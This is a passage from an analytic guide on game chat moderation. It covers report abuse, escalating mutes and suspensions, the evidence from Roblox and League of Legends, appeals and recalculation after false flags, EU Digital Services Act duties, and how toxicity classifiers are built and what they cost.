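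Morris and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They worried that a user might draw someone into a long conversation, save up the right to warn them about every message, and then issue all the warnings at once. They proposed a cap on the total and a time limit on each warning. They also suggested counting the first message in a conversation double and the first three or four replies half, because a stranger who opens a conversation is more likely to be the offender than the person who answers.

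Reports from a group of friends, like repeated flags on one word, are not independent evidence. GGWP's *Player reports* says the company's moderation software checks whether the people reporting a player often play together and often report together, and limits the effect that several reports can have within a given period. The software also gives more weight to reporters whose earlier reports its own detection confirmed. This weighting is sensible for cheating, which is GGWP's example, but it could work badly for chat, because people who correctly report veiled insults that the software can't recognise would gain no extra weight.

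A simpler defence is to let a report start a review but add nothing to the score. Xbox promises that "No volume of inaccurate reports results in an enforcement." In Rocket League, a report leads to a ban only if the system also finds forbidden language, so false reports against a polite player should have no effect, however many there are. Developers who buy their moderation tools have to make this choice themselves. For example, AccelByte's *Chat reporting and moderation* lets a studio write rules that act on reports automatically, and a rule based only on the number of reports would expose players to the kind of attack New World players described.

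A group can provoke a player until they swear and then report them. If the system checks reports against the chat log, it will confirm this one because the log contains a forbidden word. A program that scores only the reported player's messages would not detect the provocation, which a reviewer would notice by reading the other side of the conversation.

Services can also penalise people who make false reports. PlayStation said in *Staying safe on PSN* (2018) that users who continually abuse the report function could receive a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban. It also told players not to be discouraged when it took no action, since it might have lacked evidence. A service needs to distinguish abusive reports from those that lack evidence, because if it treats every rejected report as abuse, people who were really harassed will stop reporting.

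## Choosing warnings, mutes and bans

When a user's score reaches the threshold, the service has to choose a penalty. It can warn the user, limit how many messages they send, mute them, suspend their account or ban them permanently. The penalty should stop the abuse and discourage more of it, while doing little harm to users the filter wrongly flagged.

### What each penalty takes away

| Penalty | Effect on abuse | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
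|---|---|---|
| Warning | None, unless the sender heeds it | A moment's peace |
| Slower sending | Fewer messages, but a vicious one can still get through | Part of the conversation |
| Chat mute | Stops all messages while it lasts | All chat, including calls to teammates |
| Account suspension | Stops chat and play while it lasts | The game, and any event held in that time |
| Permanent ban | Stops that account for good | The account and everything bought for it |

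A permanent ban can be expensive for players who have bought items. *Punishment and Its Discontents*, a study of permanent bans in League of Legends, notes that banned players lose their purchased content as well as access to their accounts.

Services also use penalties that fall between these. Riot Games can delay a player's next match or block the player's computer, so that new accounts on it won't work either. It can also extend a penalty to a person's other accounts, so that a suspended player can't just switch to another one.

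AOL Instant Messenger slowed down users with high warning levels, and Riot tried something similar in March 2013. *League of Legends Implements Restricted Chat For Toxic Players* (Cheong, 2013) describes a new chat mode for players whom support staff or the Tribunal, a jury of other players, had identified as toxic. Restricted players could send only a few messages at first and got more as time passed, so anyone who used them on insults soon ran out. Riot hoped this would make players think about what to type, which a full mute can't do.

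League of Balkan's *Restricted Chat Experiment Results!* (2013) reproduces Riot's findings after three months. When Riot combined the chat restriction with a temporary ban, 15% fewer players returned to the Tribunal within the month. Players who completed the restriction received up to 20% fewer reports. But Riot didn't explain how it chose the comparison players, and those who completed the restriction may have been more willing to change to begin with.

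A service can sometimes reduce abuse without punishing anyone. Cummings (2013), in *GDC*, summarises a conference talk by Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's research on player behaviour. In one test, Riot made chat with the opposing team optional. Offensive language fell significantly, although players used chat in as many matches as before. Such a change can't punish anyone wrongly, but it doesn't address abuse from teammates.

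### Warnings and short time-outs

Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?* describes a typical series of escalating penalties. Users who repeatedly try to send messages that the filter blocks get a notification first, which the company calls a "nudge". If they continue, Roblox mutes them for a short time, and each further violation lengthens the mute. Repeated violations can eventually get the whole account suspended or banned.

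Roblox widened the range of its chat time-outs early in 2026, according to its *Safety Snapshot*. Small but recurring chat violations had previously led to time-outs of up to 30 minutes. The new ones last from five minutes to several days, depending on the number and severity of violations. A five-minute time-out is usually over before anyone could review it, and Roblox warns users that it may not be able to reverse short mutes immediately. The lack of prompt review is tolerable for a five-minute time-out but not for one that lasts several days.

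In 2025 experiments, Roblox found that notifications and time-outs reduced filtered chat messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. It does not disclose how many users took part, how long the tests lasted, the margins of error or how many of the warnings were mistaken. It gives only the combined effect, so the contribution of the time-outs is unknown.

Filtered messages fell partly because muted users can't send any. Some users may also have learned to disguise their swear words. The fall in penalties from abuse reports is better evidence, since those cases start with another person's complaint, not the filter. The tests came before the longer time-outs of 2026, so they don't show whether time-outs of several days work better than those of a few minutes.

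Yildirim and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on Twitter in which they warned users that their behaviour could lead to suspension. According to Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, such a warning could significantly reduce a user's hateful language one week later. A polite reminder of the rules, with no mention of suspension, might not work as well.

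Riot tested reminders aimed at all players. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* describes an experiment that began in late 2012 with 24 messages, shown in three colours and at different times, and a control group that saw none. Telling players that teammates play worse if harassed after a mistake reduced offensive language by 11% and verbal abuse by 6.2%, but the message had a strong effect only in red. Cummings reports that another red message, the question "Who will be the most sportsmanlike?", made behaviour worse.

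Riot released only a few of these results, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other messages had no effect. Lin considered the improvements too small and short-lived to change the culture of the game. Still, a message takes almost no effort to show, and a player who sees one by mistake loses nothing.

### One hour, one day or three days

The best evidence on the length of suspensions comes from two experiments that Gleason and two colleagues ran on Roblox for 26 days in July and August 2024. All three worked for the company at the time.

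The first experiment covered 511,304 users who had committed their first violation in a month. A random half received a one-hour suspension and the other half a one-day suspension. The second covered 262,745 users on their second violation in a month, who received either a one-day or three-day suspension. Because suspended users often switch accounts, the team treated all accounts that Roblox had linked to one person as a single user. The team excluded children under 13 and the most serious violations.

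The violations could involve any of Roblox's rules, not only those on chat. Every case began with a report from another user, and classifiers and human moderators reviewed the reports. The results may therefore not apply to suspensions that a word filter imposes by itself.

| Outcome | First violation: 1 hour | First violation: 1 day | Change | Second violation: 1 day | Second violation: 3 days | Change |
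|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who reoffended | 27.0% | 25.2% | −6.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% | −8.1% |
| Further penalties per user | 0.67 | 0.63 | −6.4% | 1.62 | 1.57 | −3.4% |
| Reports against each user | 4.46 | 4.26 | −4.6% | 10.50 | 10.33 | not significant |
| Hours until the next violation | 150 | 161 | +7.0% | 128 | 140 | +9.3% |
| Days active | 11.24 | 11.22 | not significant | 12.38 | 12.17 | −1.7% |
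| Hours spent on Roblox | 132 | 131 | not significant | 327 | 332 | not significant |

With so many users, the fall in reoffending is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval was 5.9% to 7.6% in the first experiment and 7.4% to 8.9% in the second. But the effects are modest. The longer suspension kept about 18 of every 1,000 users from reoffending in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

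The difference was largest while the longer suspension was still running, when it reduced reoffending by 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. A suspension that nobody could get round would have reduced it by 100%, so many users probably switched to another account. The effect then faded but was still measurable after three weeks:

| Days since the suspension began | 1 hour | 1 day | Change | 1 day | 3 days | Change |
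|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | −9% | 38.2% | 33.5% | −12% |
| 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | −6% | 53.9% | 50.1% | −7% |
| 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | −3% | 63.0% | 60.1% | −5% |

These percentages count everyone who had reoffended by that day. They are higher than the overall rates because many users joined the experiments late and the team could follow them only briefly.

Part of the effect may only be a delay. The team started counting when the suspension began, so users with longer suspensions had less time to reoffend. In the third week of the first experiment, roughly 1.1% of the one-hour group reoffended for the first time each day. If the one-day suspension had only postponed everyone's behaviour by a day, the groups would still have differed by about 1.1 percentage points after 21 days, compared with the actual difference of 1.2. A similar estimate for the second experiment gives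 2.6 points, compared with an actual difference of 2.9.

Delay alone probably doesn't explain the reduction. Users with the longer suspension spent about as much time on Roblox as the others, whether on a second account or by catching up later. They had nearly as many opportunities to offend, yet fewer of them did. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from a real change in behaviour.

The one-day suspension had the largest relative effect on first-time violators. Among users with no earlier violation on record, it reduced the share who reoffended from 12.8% to 11.2%, a relative reduction of 12.6%. The relative reduction was 9.0% for users with one to four earlier violations and 4.4% for those with five or more. But frequent violators reoffended far more often to begin with, so the reduction in percentage points was similar in all three groups, at between 1.6 and 1.9.

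First-time violators also spent 5.1% less time on Roblox if they got the longer suspension, while frequent violators showed no clear change. The drop is a commercial cost to the company, and it may also mean that some people who had broken a rule once, or whom Roblox had suspended by mistake, lost interest.

Neither experiment had a group that received only a warning, so they can't show whether a suspension was necessary at all. They also didn't test suspensions longer than three days. The one-hour suspension may have looked weaker than it was, because it started when a moderator acted and could end before the user next logged in. Those users still had to acknowledge a notice, but they lost no playing time.

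Gleason and colleagues know of only one earlier study that compared temporary suspensions. Yokotani and Takano (2022) examined an online chat platform without assigning penalties at random. They found that users were less likely to offend after a suspension, but noted no important difference between 24-hour and 48-hour suspensions.

### Faster penalties in League of Legends

Riot's penalties have changed several times since 2011, when it set up the Tribunal, where players voted on cases. Cummings reports that players had cast 105 million votes by March 2013 and agreed with Riot's staff about 80% of the time. The staff were stricter than the players. MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015) gives a figure of 98%. Neither source explains how Riot measured agreement, so players may have come to agree with staff more often, or Riot may have counted differently.

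At first, banned players often didn't know what they had done wrong. Riot then began sending "reform cards", which gave the Tribunal's judgement and the messages that had led to the ban. Later it trained software on the Tribunal's cases so that penalties could follow within minutes. After each change, Riot reported a higher reform rate, the share of punished players who avoided another penalty. The two published accounts differ on some of the details:

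| | Scientific American | MIT Technology Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reform rate with little explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Reform rate with evidence | 70% | 65% |
| Reform rate with evidence and a fast automated penalty | 92% | 92% |
| Earlier delay | two weeks to a month | up to a week |
| New delay | 5–10 minutes | within 5 minutes |

The accounts also define reform differently. For the first two rates, Scientific American counts players as reformed if they did nothing that would warrant another punishment within three months, while MIT Technology Review mentions only "a period of time". GamesIndustry.biz's *Homophobia, sexism, racism reduced to 2 percent of League of Legends matches* quotes Lin as writing that 91.6% of negative players "never commit another offense", which Riot couldn't have known about those still playing.

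The increase from 50% to 92% suggests that explanation and speed matter a great deal, but other things changed too. Riot Games' *New player reform system heads into testing* (2015) announced that the automated system would begin with racism, death threats and other extreme abuse, and punish it with two-week or permanent bans within 15 minutes of a match ending. Permanently banned players can't reoffend on the same account, so if Riot counted them, or players who quit the game, as reformed, the rate would rise without anyone behaving better. Kotaku Australia reported that Riot extended the system later in 2015 to milder but persistent abuse, which it punished with chat restrictions.

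None of the accounts describes a test in which Riot randomly gave some players fast penalties and others slow ones. It is still plausible that fast penalties work better, because a player penalized minutes after a match can remember what they typed, while a player penalized two weeks later may have forgotten the match.

Riot also published an error rate for the automated system. MIT Technology Review quotes Lin as giving one false positive in 5,000, but doesn't make clear what the 5,000 are. If they are penalties, that would be an excellent result. If they are innocent players whom the system reviewed, a million such reviews would lead to 200 wrongful penalties. The share of penalties that were wrong would then depend on how many guilty players the system caught.

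Ten years later, Riot seemed doubtful about severe penalties. Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System* (2025) reproduces a post by the designer Matt Leung-Harrison, who wrote that harsher punishments had not meaningfully changed how often players offended. Fewer than 10% reoffended after a penalty, which he took as a sign that an immediate warning or a one-day ban was usually enough. His conclusion seems to contradict the Roblox experiments, but a company could easily overlook an improvement of 7% or 8% if it didn't assign penalties at random. Leung-Harrison was writing about flaming in chat and sabotage in play, and gave no separate figures for chat.

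Riot prefers light penalties partly because Lin's team found that most toxicity came from ordinary players having a bad day. About 1% of players were consistently toxic, but they produced only about 5% of the toxicity, according to Scientific American. On Xbox and in Rocket League, about a third of punished players were punished again, which suggests a larger role for repeat offenders, but those figures count penalties, not messages. If Lin is right, banning the worst 1% would leave about 95% of the abuse in place, whereas a warning or mild penalty that reaches everyone could reduce much more of it.

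### When one message is enough

Escalating penalties make sense for mild insults because a single one does limited harm and the sender may stop after a warning. A credible threat or a racial slur can do serious harm the first time. Riot Games' *Instant Feedback System FAQ* describes restrictions on chat or ranked matches for milder offences, but extreme language can lead directly to a two-week or permanent suspension.

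In 2023, Riot Games described a feature that detects "zero tolerance" chat during a match, blocks the message, mutes the sender and shows all the players that it has done so. Because the target never receives the message and the sender can't send more, Riot has less need to suspend the player immediately and can decide afterwards whether to do so.

Until 2026, a League of Legends player with a chat ban for severe abuse could go straight into another match. Riot Games then announced that hate speech, threats of violence and severe aggression would lead to bans from playing. The change arrived in early March with the update described in *League of Legends Patch 26.5 Notes* (Cabreros, Haas and Earnest, 2026). Mild flaming does not lead to these bans, but players who do it often enough still face penalties.

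Riot's stated reason for the new bans was that players thought it wrong to see people who had "said awful things" immediately queuing for more games. That is an argument about fairness, and Riot offered no evidence that the new bans would reduce abuse more than chat bans had. It said it was confident in its detection models but didn't publish an error rate.

NetEase, the developer of the team shooter Marvel Rivals, also announced tougher speech penalties on 15 October 2026 (Kicevski, 2026, *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation*). According to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals addresses the game's toxic speech problem*, penalties now depend on the type and severity of the violation and on the player's record, with "significantly harsher penalties" for severe or repeated offences. The changes cover voice as well as text and come with a new policy page (DeFelice,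 2026, *Marvel Rivals Toughens Penalties for Toxic Chat*). Webb (2026), in *NetEase Reverses Marvel Rivals Mod Ban Wave, Restores Accounts*, repeats another site's report that players now risk year-long chat bans.

The announcement came after a faulty NetEase update in September removed the "Hate Speech" option from the game's reporting menu. Slurs then became far more common, according to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals' creative director addresses hate speech controversy*. If the missing option was the cause, players were reacting to a lower chance of punishment rather than to shorter penalties, so a year-long ban may deter few people if they don't expect to get one.

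A service that skips steps is acting on a single message, so it needs to know how reliable the flag is as well as how serious the offence would be. Some slurs have almost no innocent use, whereas apparent threats are common in games about fighting. When Riot announced its automated penalties in 2015, one player asked how the system would treat "Ashe I'm going to fucking murder u! :P", a remark to someone playing the character Ashe that looks like a death threat from the words alone.

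If a filter imposes 1,000 penalties for single messages and is right 95% of the time, it penalizes 50 innocent people. Muting them for a half-hour match takes away 25 hours of chat in total, while suspending them for two weeks takes away 700 days of access to the game. The software could therefore block the message and mute the sender immediately, but leave a moderator to read the conversation before imposing a longer penalty. Riot took a similar precaution in 2015, when its staff checked the automated system's first few thousand cases by hand.

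### Longer penalties and innocent users

The Roblox experiments are the best argument for longer suspensions, and they also allow a rough estimate of the harm to innocent users. Based on the first experiment, if a service suspended 1,000 users for a day instead of an hour, about 18 fewer would reoffend during the period studied. If 5% of the 1,000 had done nothing wrong, those 50 users would each lose another 23 hours, or 1,150 hours in total. That is about 64 hours of innocent people's time for each person kept from reoffending, which might be justified to prevent racist abuse, but hardly to prevent a few swear words.

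The result is much worse if a service relies on a weak filter to decide whom to suspend. At the rate of abuse found on Twitch, about 59% of Smokey's flags would be wrong. If a service suspended 1,000 people on single flags of that quality, nearly 600 would be innocent, and the longer suspension would keep them out for almost 14,000 extra hours in total. The longer suspension would probably also prevent fewer offences, because fewer of the 1,000 would be offenders. The suspensions in Roblox's experiments followed a report and a review, so the experiments don't justify day-long suspensions based only on a word list.

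Research on punishment outside games is mixed on whether harsher penalties work better. Gleason and colleagues cite reviews of criminology in which harsher punishment doesn't seem to deter crime, and a study of schools in which more severe suspensions failed to improve behaviour. But drivers who lost their licences for 91 to 180 days had lower offence rates than those who lost them for 30 days or less. In an experiment with children, time-outs of 15 and 30 minutes both reduced bad behaviour by 35%, while one-minute time-outs were followed by a 12% increase. A very short penalty may be useless, but beyond a certain point more time seems to add little. No published test shows where that point lies for chat mutes.

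Punishment may not be enough to stop repeat offenders. In the first Roblox experiment, about 40% of users with five or more earlier violations reoffended, whether their punishment lasted an hour or a day. *Community Begins Where Moderation Ends*, another study of League of Legends, argues that punishment alone doesn't reform people and that other community members should help offenders change. This could work for players who want to improve. Leung-Harrison describes a group of about 0.1% of players whose behaviour is repeatedly egregious, and many of them continue until Riot bans them permanently. Banning these players mainly protects everyone else, and only until they get another account.

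Escalation makes false positives more harmful because each wrongful penalty makes the next one longer. Under a system like Rocket League's, in which the fourth ban was typically permanent, a player whose surname is on the word list could lose their account after four wrongful bans for that name. Riot Games lets players return to milder penalties by behaving well, which helps someone who misbehaved briefly but not a player who keeps being flagged for a surname and has no bad behaviour to correct.

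An operator can limit this damage by capping the penalties that software imposes alone. The software could warn a user, then mute them for five minutes and later for an hour, but a moderator would have to read the flagged messages before any harsher penalty. Penalties that nobody had reviewed would not count towards a suspension. This would take some of the moderators' time, but only for users who kept getting flagged after several short mutes. A moderator who found the same harmless word in every flagged message could remove it from the list for everyone.

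## Explaining and reversing a wrong penalty

Even a careful operator will penalise some innocent people, and they can't contest a decision they don't understand. Predecessor, a team battle game from Omeda Studios, moderates its chat with GGWP's software. Predecessor's *Toxicity Report* (2023) explains that the software sometimes takes a moment to apply a mute, so the offender may send a few more messages first. Someone who types a slur and then "gg" may believe that the game muted them for "gg".

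### What a penalty notice should include

A useful notice quotes every message that counted towards the penalty, names the rule, and gives the length of the penalty and a way to appeal. An invented example:

> Our software has muted you in text chat for 24 hours, until 20:15 on 4 March. It flagged two messages from 3 March under rule 3 (insults): "you absolute dick" at 19:52 and "Moby Dick is a joke boss" at 20:14. Each added 2 points. With 1 point from 20 February, your total is 5, which leads to a mute. No person has reviewed this decision. You can appeal until 3 September.

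The player can accept the first flag and contest the second. Without the second flag, the total would be 3 and the player would not be muted. If the notice had said only "24-hour mute for harassment", the player would probably have contested the wrong message.

The penalty notice needs to include earlier flags because they can determine how long a new penalty lasts. Predecessor's *Toxicity Report #4* describes a system in which the length depends on the player's entire history in the game, so two people who type the same insult can get mutes of different lengths.

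Quoting the messages may also prevent further abuse, since players who see the evidence appear less likely to reoffend, according to Riot's figures. The notice shouldn't name whoever reported the messages, because the penalized player might take revenge on them.

### Mutes that end before anyone reviews them

Unity's transparency report, required by the EU's Digital Services Act, gives a median of 134 hours for closing complaints about one of the company's services. That is over five and a half days, long enough for a three-day mute to end. Moderators could save some users part of their penalty by first reviewing appeals against the penalties that will end soonest, but an appeal against a five-minute mute can only correct the user's record.

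According to Predecessor's *Toxicity Report #3* (2024), Omeda's software uses a lower threshold for mutes that last a single match, so that it can stop possible abuse quickly. The company accepts slightly lower accuracy in return. These mutes carry no account penalty and don't count towards the longer, escalating suspensions, so a player muted by mistake loses chat for one match. For permanent mutes, Omeda requires a person to check the flags and make the decision.

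If each mute is longer than the last, a user has a good reason to appeal a five-minute mute that ended yesterday, because it would make the next one longer. The service should allow such appeals.

### Undoing the penalties that followed

Suppose a service gives a warning for 1 or 2 points, a one-day mute for 3 or 4, a three-day mute for 5 to 7 and a 14-day suspension for 8 or more. Points stay on the record for 90 days. A player quotes a slur while asking how to report the person who used it, and the filter flags the message. The player later sends two real insults.

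| Day | Message | Points | Total | Penalty | Total without the false flag | Correct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quotes a slur to report it | 4 | 4 | 1-day mute | 0 | none |
| 6 | "you idiot" | 1 | 5 | 3-day mute | 1 | warning |
| 15 | "trash team, uninstall" | 3 | 8 | 14-day suspension | 4 | 1-day mute |

The player appeals the suspension, and a moderator reads the appeal on day 18. The mistake was made two weeks earlier, so the suspension will seem right if the moderator looks only at the latest message, which is abusive.

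Once the moderator cancels the first flag, the service should recalculate everything after it. The correct penalty on day 15 was a one-day mute, which would have ended on day 16, so the service should lift the suspension at once. It should also change the three-day mute on the record to a warning. The user keeps the 4 points for the two real insults.

A partial correction would still harm the player. If the service removed the 4 false points but let the suspension run, the player would stay suspended for another 11 days. If it lifted the suspension but kept the points, the player's next use of "idiot" would bring the total to 9 and trigger another suspension.

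When scores fade, the service has to subtract only what remains of the false flag. With a half-life of seven days, a 4-point flag from 14 days ago now adds only 1 point to the score. Subtracting all 4 would also remove points the player got for real insults. The service must also work out what the score should have been on the date of each later penalty. It therefore needs to keep the date and points of every flag, even though it can update the running score without them.

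Some penalties depend on an earlier one even when no points are involved. Omeda, for example, can ban players for evading an existing ban. If the original ban was a mistake, the service should cancel the evasion ban too.

### One fault, thousands of bans

A moderator who reverses one penalty may have found a fault that affected many other people. In July 2026, Discord admitted that its safety system had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts since May. The error concerned images, not chat messages. Dellinger (2026) explains in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that the system compares images with known harmful material. It had wrongly matched harmless pictures such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user reported a permanent suspension for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

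Discord expects some false matches, and its staff are supposed to review each one before Discord acts against an account. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the system should only have paused the user's uploads during the review. A bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug kept bans from lifting automatically. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records that, as a result, even accounts Discord had cleared stayed banned.

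Discord's support team counted about 8,200 mistakenly banned accounts up to the start of July, and another 200 over one weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, as saying about 8,000, plus the same 200. Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central reports that a user-written note attached to the company's post disputed this.

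Discord has over 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected roughly one in 24,000, too few to stand out in overall figures. A simple daily check for accounts that were still banned after a reviewer had cleared them could have found it much sooner. Similarly, when operators of chat filters remove a bad entry from the word list, they can find and recalculate every penalty to which that entry contributed, without waiting for users to appeal.

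### Finding mistakes that nobody appeals

Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026) reports that Xbox received 332,000 appeals against bans and other penalties in 2025, and that 26% of them, or about 86,000, succeeded. These figures cover every kind of violation, not only chat. At Unity, users of one group of services won 97 of 615 appeals, or 16%.

These percentages don't show how many penalties were wrong, because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone penalized. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who typed a slur, but many innocent people don't bother, especially if the penalty is short. The table shows two invented services that each impose 10,000 penalties and judge every appeal correctly.

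| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong penalties | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Wronged users who appeal | 100 | 100 |
| Guilty users who appeal | 285 | 285 |
| Successful appeals | 100 of 385 (26%) | 100 of 385 (26%) |
| Wrong penalties that remain | 400 | 1,900 |

Both services could report the same 26% as Xbox, although B makes four times as many mistakes.

To measure the real error rate, an operator has to audit a random sample of all penalties, including those nobody appealed. Reviewers should read the conversation around each flagged message. They may tend to agree with the software if they know it penalised the user, so the operator should mix in conversations that led to no penalty and hide which are which. The operator should also sample short mutes and long suspensions separately, because short mutes are usually far more common and would fill most of a combined sample.

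Omeda has published two error rates for Predecessor. In 2023 its staff checked the records of players who said the game had wrongly muted them, and found that roughly 3% of those mutes were mistakes. In 2024 the company reported that about 2% of the longer chat suspensions it had checked were wrong. The two figures don't show an improvement, because the first comes only from players who complained. That first figure is surprisingly low compared with Xbox's 26%. The penalties may have been more accurate, or Omeda's staff may have been stricter judges.

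The 2% figure is encouraging, but Predecessor's report doesn't say how many suspensions the staff checked or how they chose them. If they found 8 mistakes in a random sample of 400, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 4%. If they found 1 in a random sample of 50, it could be from about 0.4% to 10.5%. The figure also leaves out the single-match mutes, where mistakes should be more common because the threshold is lower.

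Even a 2% error rate can affect many people. By early 2024, 9% of Predecessor's players had received some kind of lasting mute. In a game with 100,000 players, that would be 9,000 people. If each had received one mute and 2% of the mutes were wrong, about 180 people would have been muted by mistake.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes some of these practices compulsory. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a hosting service removes a user's content or suspends all or part of the user's access because the user broke its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". A mute seems to count as a partial suspension. The statement must include the facts, the term the user broke, the length of the penalty where relevant, and the ways to contest it. The service must also disclose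 whether software found the content or made the decision. The user must receive the statement no later than the day the penalty starts.

Articles 20 and 21 give further rights to users of online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' content public. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after it informs a user of a penalty. If a complaint shows that the penalty was unjustified, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay". Software may impose the original penalty by itself, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who lose their Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. If no qualified person supervises those appeals, Meta is breaking this rule in the EU.

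Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs them little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. But the body's decision isn't binding, and it normally has 90 days to decide. That is far too slow for a week-long mute, though the process may help someone who has permanently lost an account.

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires services to publish yearly figures on complaints, the median time to decide them and the number of reversals. Services must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The article doesn't require a random audit, so a company could try to estimate the error rate from appeals alone.

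Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets, don't have to publish these reports or follow Articles 20 and 21. They must still give reasons under Article 17 if they run a hosting service. Platforms the EU has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users there, are not exempt.

How far the Act covers chat in games is less clear. Private messages fall outside the rules for online platforms because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. A channel that automatically admits anyone counts as public. Match chat is harder to classify, since only a few people can read it but the game, not the sender, usually chooses them. The Act also excludes a "minor and purely ancillary feature" that people can't use without the main service, and gives the comments section of an online newspaper as a possible example.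 A company could argue that the text box in a shooting game is such a feature. The argument would be weaker for a game that people join largely to talk.

Even Article 17 may not apply to match chat, because it covers only hosting. The European Union lists services for communication between individuals as examples of a "mere conduit", which transmits information without keeping it longer than necessary. A game that stores its chat logs to check reports made later looks more like a host, but the Act leaves such questions to be settled case by case. Article 14 applies to both hosts and mere conduits of any size. It requires them to explain in their terms of service how they moderate content, including any use of algorithms and human review, and how they handle complaints.

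## How learned toxicity classifiers work and where they err

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text tend to go with abuse, so nobody has to list words or choose their weights. But people still choose the examples and label them as abusive or not, and those decisions cause many of the classifier's errors.

### From labelled comments to a score

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained a classifier to find personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They first took a random sample of 37,611 comments. Fewer than 1% were attacks, which was too few to learn from, so they added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17% of those were attacks.

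At least ten paid online workers then judged each comment. The team tested the workers and dropped those who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right. The rest still often disagreed, scoring only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A training program works with numbers, so the team turned each comment into counts. They tried counting single words and pairs of words, then runs of one to five characters. The character runs gave better results, probably because misspellings affect them less. For example, "idi0t" and "idiot" are different words, but both contain "idi".

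The program then gives every feature a weight and adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, it adds a constant to the weights of the features in a message to get a total, z, and turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model has learned a constant of −3 and weights of 3 for "idiot", 1.5 for "you are" and −1.5 for "I'm such". All other features have a weight of 0.

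| Message | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| you are an idiot | −3 + 3 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| lol I'm such an idiot | −3 + 3 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

A word list that contains "idiot" flags both messages. This invented model, with a threshold of 0.5, flags only the first, because the surrounding words change the total.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested their model on comments not used in training. When given an attack and a harmless comment, the model scored the attack higher about 97% of the time, which was roughly as good as pooling the judgements of three workers. The team then chose a threshold of 0.425, at which false positives and false negatives were equally common and precision and recall were both 63%. In a random sample of 10,000 comments containing 90 attacks, the classifier would find about 57 attacks, miss 33 and wrongly flag about 34 harmless comments. Precision is far below 97% because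 attacks are rare.

### Three generations of classifier

Models that count words capture little information about word order. In Dota 2, a player who carries wins the match for the team, and one who feeds keeps dying. "He carried, you fed" and "you carried, he fed" contain the same four words, but only the first insults the reader. Counting pairs of adjacent words distinguishes the two messages, but it doesn't connect words that are far apart.

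The second generation uses transformers, a type of neural network that represents each word with numbers that depend on the other words in the message. Developers first train a transformer on a lot of ordinary text, then train it further on labelled comments, which is called fine-tuning. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, on 2,613 labelled Dota 2 messages in only 49 minutes on an ordinary processor.

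The third type, a large language model, can classify messages without new labelled examples. The operator sends it a written policy along with each message. The policy in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), for example, reserves the label "identity attack" for hostility towards a protected group and excludes messages that only mention an identity or discuss discrimination. Several companies also offer guard models, which are language models further trained to judge text against a safety policy.

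The costs differ enormously, as Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen's figures from October 2025 show:

| | Simple classifier | Fine-tuned transformer | Language model with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear model | DistilBERT | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Time per message | 35 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 700 to 1,100 milliseconds |
| Cost per million messages | $0.50 | $5 | About $1,400 |
| To change what it flags | Label examples and retrain | Label examples and retrain | Edit the instructions |

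The simple classifier in the table uses a transformer to turn each message into 768 numbers, so a model that only counts words should be even cheaper. The estimate for the language models may be too high. It is about the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI charged many times more for GPT-4, and both models were already old.

An operator can also avoid per-message charges by running an open guard model on its own hardware. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor.

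Ready-made classifiers fall between these extremes in price. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial services. OpenAI's and Google Jigsaw's were free. At the listed prices, checking a million messages of up to 100 characters would cost about $100 with Amazon, $400 with Microsoft and $500 with Google Cloud.

Language models are the easiest to adapt. If players invent a new insult, the operator can add a sentence to the policy and use it at once, whereas a trained classifier needs new labelled examples. On its support forum, Discourse, which makes forum software, recommended a language-model tool over an older classifier partly because each community can adapt it. But a new sentence can change decisions about unrelated messages, so the operator should test each version of the policy on labelled messages first.

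### Google's Perspective API

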